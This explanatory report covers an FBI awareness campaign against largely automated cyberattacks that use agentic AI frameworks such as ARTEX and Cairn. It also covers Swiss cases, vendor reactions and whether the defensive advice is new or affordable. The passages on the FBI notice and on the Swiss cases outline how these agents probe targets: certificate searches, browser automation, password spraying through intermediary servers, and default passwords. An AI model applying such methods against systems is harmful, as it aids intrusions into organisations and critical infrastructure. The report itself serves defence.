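The FBI published its PSA on Saturday 5 December, the sixth day of Countershift. It had warned about one tool in its FLASH of 13 November, but in the PSA it described ARTEX as "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks, and warned about attackers who use ARTEX "and other SI frameworks". It said that attack campaigns since at least October had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement.

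According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), an aggregator's summary, the notice extends the warning to the whole class of agentic frameworks but names no victims and doesn't count incidents. Without a count, readers can't tell whether the other frameworks are already common or the FBI expects them to become so. Greig provides some support for the broader warning, reporting that Google saw attackers use Cairn against US aerospace companies and that Amazon linked Cairn to Chinese hackers who broke into several Asian universities.

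The wider warning matters to security teams because searching logs for "artex" won't reveal an attacker who uses Cairn. Teams have to look for behaviour that the tools share.

The notice is unusually technical for a PSA. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, counts 102 internet addresses in it. The FBI also says that attackers using such addresses searched public records of website security certificates to find an organisation's lesser-known sites. They used software that controls a web browser to study login pages, and collected technical descriptions of the data in Oracle's human resources system. They also tried passwords on many accounts through intermediary servers, which hide where an attack comes from.

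Some of the attackers' files recorded that systems requiring a login had refused access. The activity on the list therefore includes attempts that failed, at least at first, so an organisation that finds one of these addresses in its logs was not necessarily breached.

The FBI says it based its description of ARTEX activity on its own investigations and on reports it had received. That is an improvement on the FLASH, which relied heavily on research that companies had already published.

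### No announced arrests

Skinner reports that the FBI announced no arrests or charges when it issued the PSA and did not identify the people responsible. No arrests, charges or seizures aimed at ARTEX's users or developer appear to have become public by 6 December.

The developer would be difficult to prosecute. Greig writes that press reports identify him as a Chinese engineer. China has no extradition treaty with the United States, and publishing a security tool is generally legal. US prosecutors would probably need evidence that he meant to help criminals, but his stated purpose was authorised testing.

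Some users may be easier to reach, particularly criminals in countries that cooperate with the FBI. Even so, the first known malicious campaigns with ARTEX were only about four months old, and prosecutors often keep charges secret until they can make an arrest. The PSA also contains a hint of progress. It describes scripts stored on the attackers' own infrastructure, so someone must have examined at least some of those machines, though the FBI doesn't say whether investigators seized them, got help from a hosting company or found them open to the internet.

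### Switzerland's first confirmed cases

Attacks by AI agents were also reaching smaller countries. On 24 November, six days before Countershift began, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced the country's first confirmed cases. The NCSC said in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* that attackers had used agentic frameworks against organisations in at least two sectors and had broken in every time.

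Two days later the agency's director, Florian Schütz, gave slightly different figures to SRF, the Swiss public broadcaster. Constantin (2026), in *AI agents 'cannot get into a system' without a flaw*, reports that Schütz counted five confirmed cases, four of them successful break-ins. Three of the five attacks targeted critical infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded. Schütz said there had been no major outages. The attackers' identity was unknown, and SRF did not explain why the number of successes had changed.

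Four successes in five attempts is a poor guide to how often such attacks work, because a company is much more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. Failed attempts can look like the automated scanning that every website receives. Microsoft, which could also see failed attempts, found that most of the targeting in the Storm-0940 campaign was unsuccessful.

The Swiss cases are more useful as evidence of how the agents got in. According to the NCSC, such agents try factory-set and weak passwords and look for publicly known flaws in internet-facing software. It advised companies to install critical updates for that software within 24 hours of release. CISA's shortest deadline for US federal agencies is three days.

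### Who responded to Countershift

Most press coverage relayed the FBI's description of the campaign. Otto was more careful than most about the three-hour figure, noting that the announcement did not say how common such fast attacks were. Zurier collected comments from five people at security companies, who saw the government as responding to the November outages and the recent breaches. gHale quoted a sixth, Jason Brown of iCOUNTER. All six work for vendors, so the table lists what their companies sell.

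| Commentator | Company and business | View |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Thomas | Frenos, security assessments for industrial systems | Glad the FBI is taking the threat seriously, but "I think we're late" |
| John Strand | Black Hills Information Security, penetration testing and training | The government is right to issue warnings, and organisations should hire staff now |
| Louis Eichenbaum | ColorTokens, software that divides networks | Deciding in advance who can act is practical advice |
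| Roy Katmor | Orchid Security, identity management | Welcomes the focus on machine identities, but guidance alone won't be enough |
| Darren Guccione | Keeper Security, password and access management | CISA is right to stress basic security over AI products |
| Jason Brown | iCOUNTER, risk intelligence | The FBI is right to focus on attackers' new methods, many of which exploit suppliers |

Commentators' recommendations often match what they sell. Strand, whose company trains security staff, expects demand for experienced people to rise sharply. Katmor, who sells software, argues that companies can't counter automated attacks by hiring more people. Either may be right, but both have a financial interest in how organisations spend their money.

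Brown's comment is the most specific about the campaign's content. He said attackers may hide code in a supplier's update, steal a key that a supplier's software uses, or pose as a vendor to get an account, in each case exploiting the trust between two companies to get in. These examples correspond to three of the FBI's six shifts. He criticised companies' own programmes for checking suppliers as too slow, but did not fault the FBI's advice.

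Thomas's complaint about timing has some basis. Attackers were using ARTEX by August, Microsoft described the ConnectWise attack on 21 October, and Countershift began almost six weeks after that. The FBI had issued its FLASH in the meantime, but Thomas wanted something faster than either a FLASH or a campaign. He said that if the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, the fourth should hear about it while it can still act.

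Neither industry associations nor members of Congress appear to have published reactions in the first week. Before the launch, on 17 November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that the country's defences "are not keeping pace" with AI. They called for a national effort to confront AI-enabled threats, according to *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026). The letter shows that there was support in both parties for doing more, but it predates the campaign and so doesn't show what either senator thought of it.

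### Is the advice new?

Most of the advice is old. *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA said many of its longstanding best practices were still critical. Readers who followed Operation Winter SHIELD will recognise the advice on suppliers, account permissions and rehearsals. The clearest additions are the limits on AI tools and the identity checks for remote hiring.

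The best argument for repeating old advice is that the attacks are also old. CISA says the frameworks don't change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. SMEX, a digital rights group that sells no security products, made the same argument two weeks before the launch. In *ARTEX Didn't Invent New Attacks. It Ended Our Grace Period* (Ladkani, 2026), the group wrote that ARTEX exploits weaknesses SMEX had warned about for years. Mistakes that organisations could once leave for months without harm can now cause trouble in an afternoon.

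In an essay summarised by Zorz, Florian Roth of Nextron Systems, another security vendor, argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets. Everyone else mostly faced simple automated scans. Roth says AI agents are now cheap enough to use for examining an ordinary company closely, including its forgotten web addresses, old programs and archived web pages. A small firm can therefore no longer count on being too obscure to attract attention.

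Roth therefore recommends "defensive minimalism", which means removing everything an attacker could reach that staff don't need for their work. This goes further than keeping every system updated. For example, a company would delete an old customer portal that nobody uses, and would then no longer need to monitor or patch it. The steps are familiar, but far more organisations now have a reason to take them.

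The argument for old advice would weaken if agents regularly found flaws that nobody knew about. Amazon's report on the university attacks raises that possibility. According to Greig, it said hackers had allegedly used Cairn to discover a zero-day, a flaw with no fix yet. Installing updates quickly doesn't help against such a flaw, but removing unnecessary systems and dividing the network still does, so the old advice would remain useful in a different order of priority.

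### Can small organisations afford it?

A county can follow some of the advice in an afternoon without buying anything, for example by deciding who may disconnect a server or by taking an unused login page off the internet.

Watching for attacks overnight is much harder to afford. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees, even before holidays and sick leave, and a utility with one IT employee can't do that. If 20 utilities shared a team of five, each would pay for a quarter of a position. Thomas and Eichenbaum want the federal government to help fund roughly this kind of arrangement. An analyst at a shared centre wouldn't know each plant, so Thomas also wants regional responders who understand industrial systems, and help for utilities to train and keep their own staff. Eichenbaum would add ready-made detection rules for the tools that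 operators already own.

Security companies would probably receive much of that money, but the need is real. Hiring may soon get harder. If Strand is right that demand and pay will rise, a rural hospital will have to compete with banks for the same people.

The federal government has begun to offer some direct help. *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals* (Geller, 2026) describes a pilot that started in October for these hospitals, which are among the most vulnerable infrastructure operators. The pilot could become a model for water systems and county governments, but Countershift doesn't appear to include a similar service.

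Small IT teams also had other federal requests. Skinner reports that CISA, the NSA and the White House cyber office were urging organisations to move faster to stronger encryption, although they saw no immediate and widespread threat. A hospital with two technicians can't replace its encryption, list its machine identities and rehearse a shutdown in the same month. It would need the FBI, or someone else, to help it choose what to do first.

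### Does a voluntary campaign change what organisations do?

Nobody has to follow Countershift's advice. CISA's earlier voluntary programmes give some idea of how many organisations might.

The most useful figures come from CISA's Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot, which began in 2023. CISA searched for internet-facing devices with flaws that ransomware gangs were known to exploit, then told the owners. It sent 1,754 notices that year. Later scans indicated that the owners of 852 devices, or 49%, had fixed them, taken them offline or protected them in another way.

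That is a good result for a letter recipients can ignore. But the pilot had no comparison group, and some owners would have fixed their devices anyway. About half of the devices showed no such change, even though CISA had told each owner about a specific problem. General advice to "secure machine identities" will probably persuade a smaller share.

A related CISA programme warns organisations when intruders have got in but have not yet locked the data. The agency sent more than 1,200 of these warnings in 2023. Early that year it said many recipients had removed the intruders in time, but it did not give a rate.

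Evidence on broad advice is weaker. In 2022 CISA published its Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a short list of voluntary practices for critical infrastructure. It later studied 7,791 organisations enrolled in its free scanning service, using data from August 2022 to August 2024, and found the most benefit in health care, water, communications and government services. However, organisations that sign up for scanning are probably more interested in security than most. An external scan also can't show whether a hospital has rehearsed its response plan.

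The health sector has its own version of these goals. *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), from ASPR, the federal office responsible for health emergencies, recommends a free tool that hospitals can use to measure themselves against the goals. An FBI agent could ask a hospital to use it in December and again in February. The bureau would then have a simple measure of change, if the hospital answered honestly both times.

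Countershift could do better than a list on a website because field offices can talk to organisations individually. An agent who tells a utility that its remote-access page accepts a password alone is giving the kind of specific warning that worked about half the time in CISA's pilot. A speech to 200 people is much closer to the general advice in the performance goals. The balance between individual warnings and speeches will probably matter more than the total number of meetings.

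Strand suggested that voluntary advice can also have an effect because an organisation that has received a warning may later have to explain how it responded. A board that expects questions from customers or a court has a reason to act, even without a legal duty to follow the FBI's advice. The prospect of those questions could also make some companies avoid meeting the bureau at all.

### Is 90 days enough?

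Some of the work can be done by March. An organisation can name its emergency decision-makers in a day and test their telephone numbers the same week. It should also be able to list its most important machine identities or practise one manual procedure by then.

Cantwell and Rounds wrote that testing and installing fixes across connected systems can take weeks or months and may disrupt essential services. Separating a factory's controls from its office network, or replacing an old program that accepts only a permanent password, could take a year and depend on next year's budget.

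The FBI could reasonably answer that the campaign only has to get this work started. Its advice will still apply after 1 March, and managers who have met an agent will still be able to call them. A deadline can also help technicians get time with their board. This answer depends on field offices keeping up the contacts afterwards, and the FBI has not announced what will follow the campaign.

The threat could also change considerably within the 90 days. ThreatRoundup reports that 7,596 (90%) of the 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles in a crawl that ended on 24 November first appeared after the developer withdrew the code on 8 October. Some may have been running before a scan first found them, but if the use of such tools is growing at anything like that pace, advice from November may need revision well before March. The FBI had already published new technical details by the end of the first week,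 so an organisation that reads the campaign's web page only once will miss part of what it needs.
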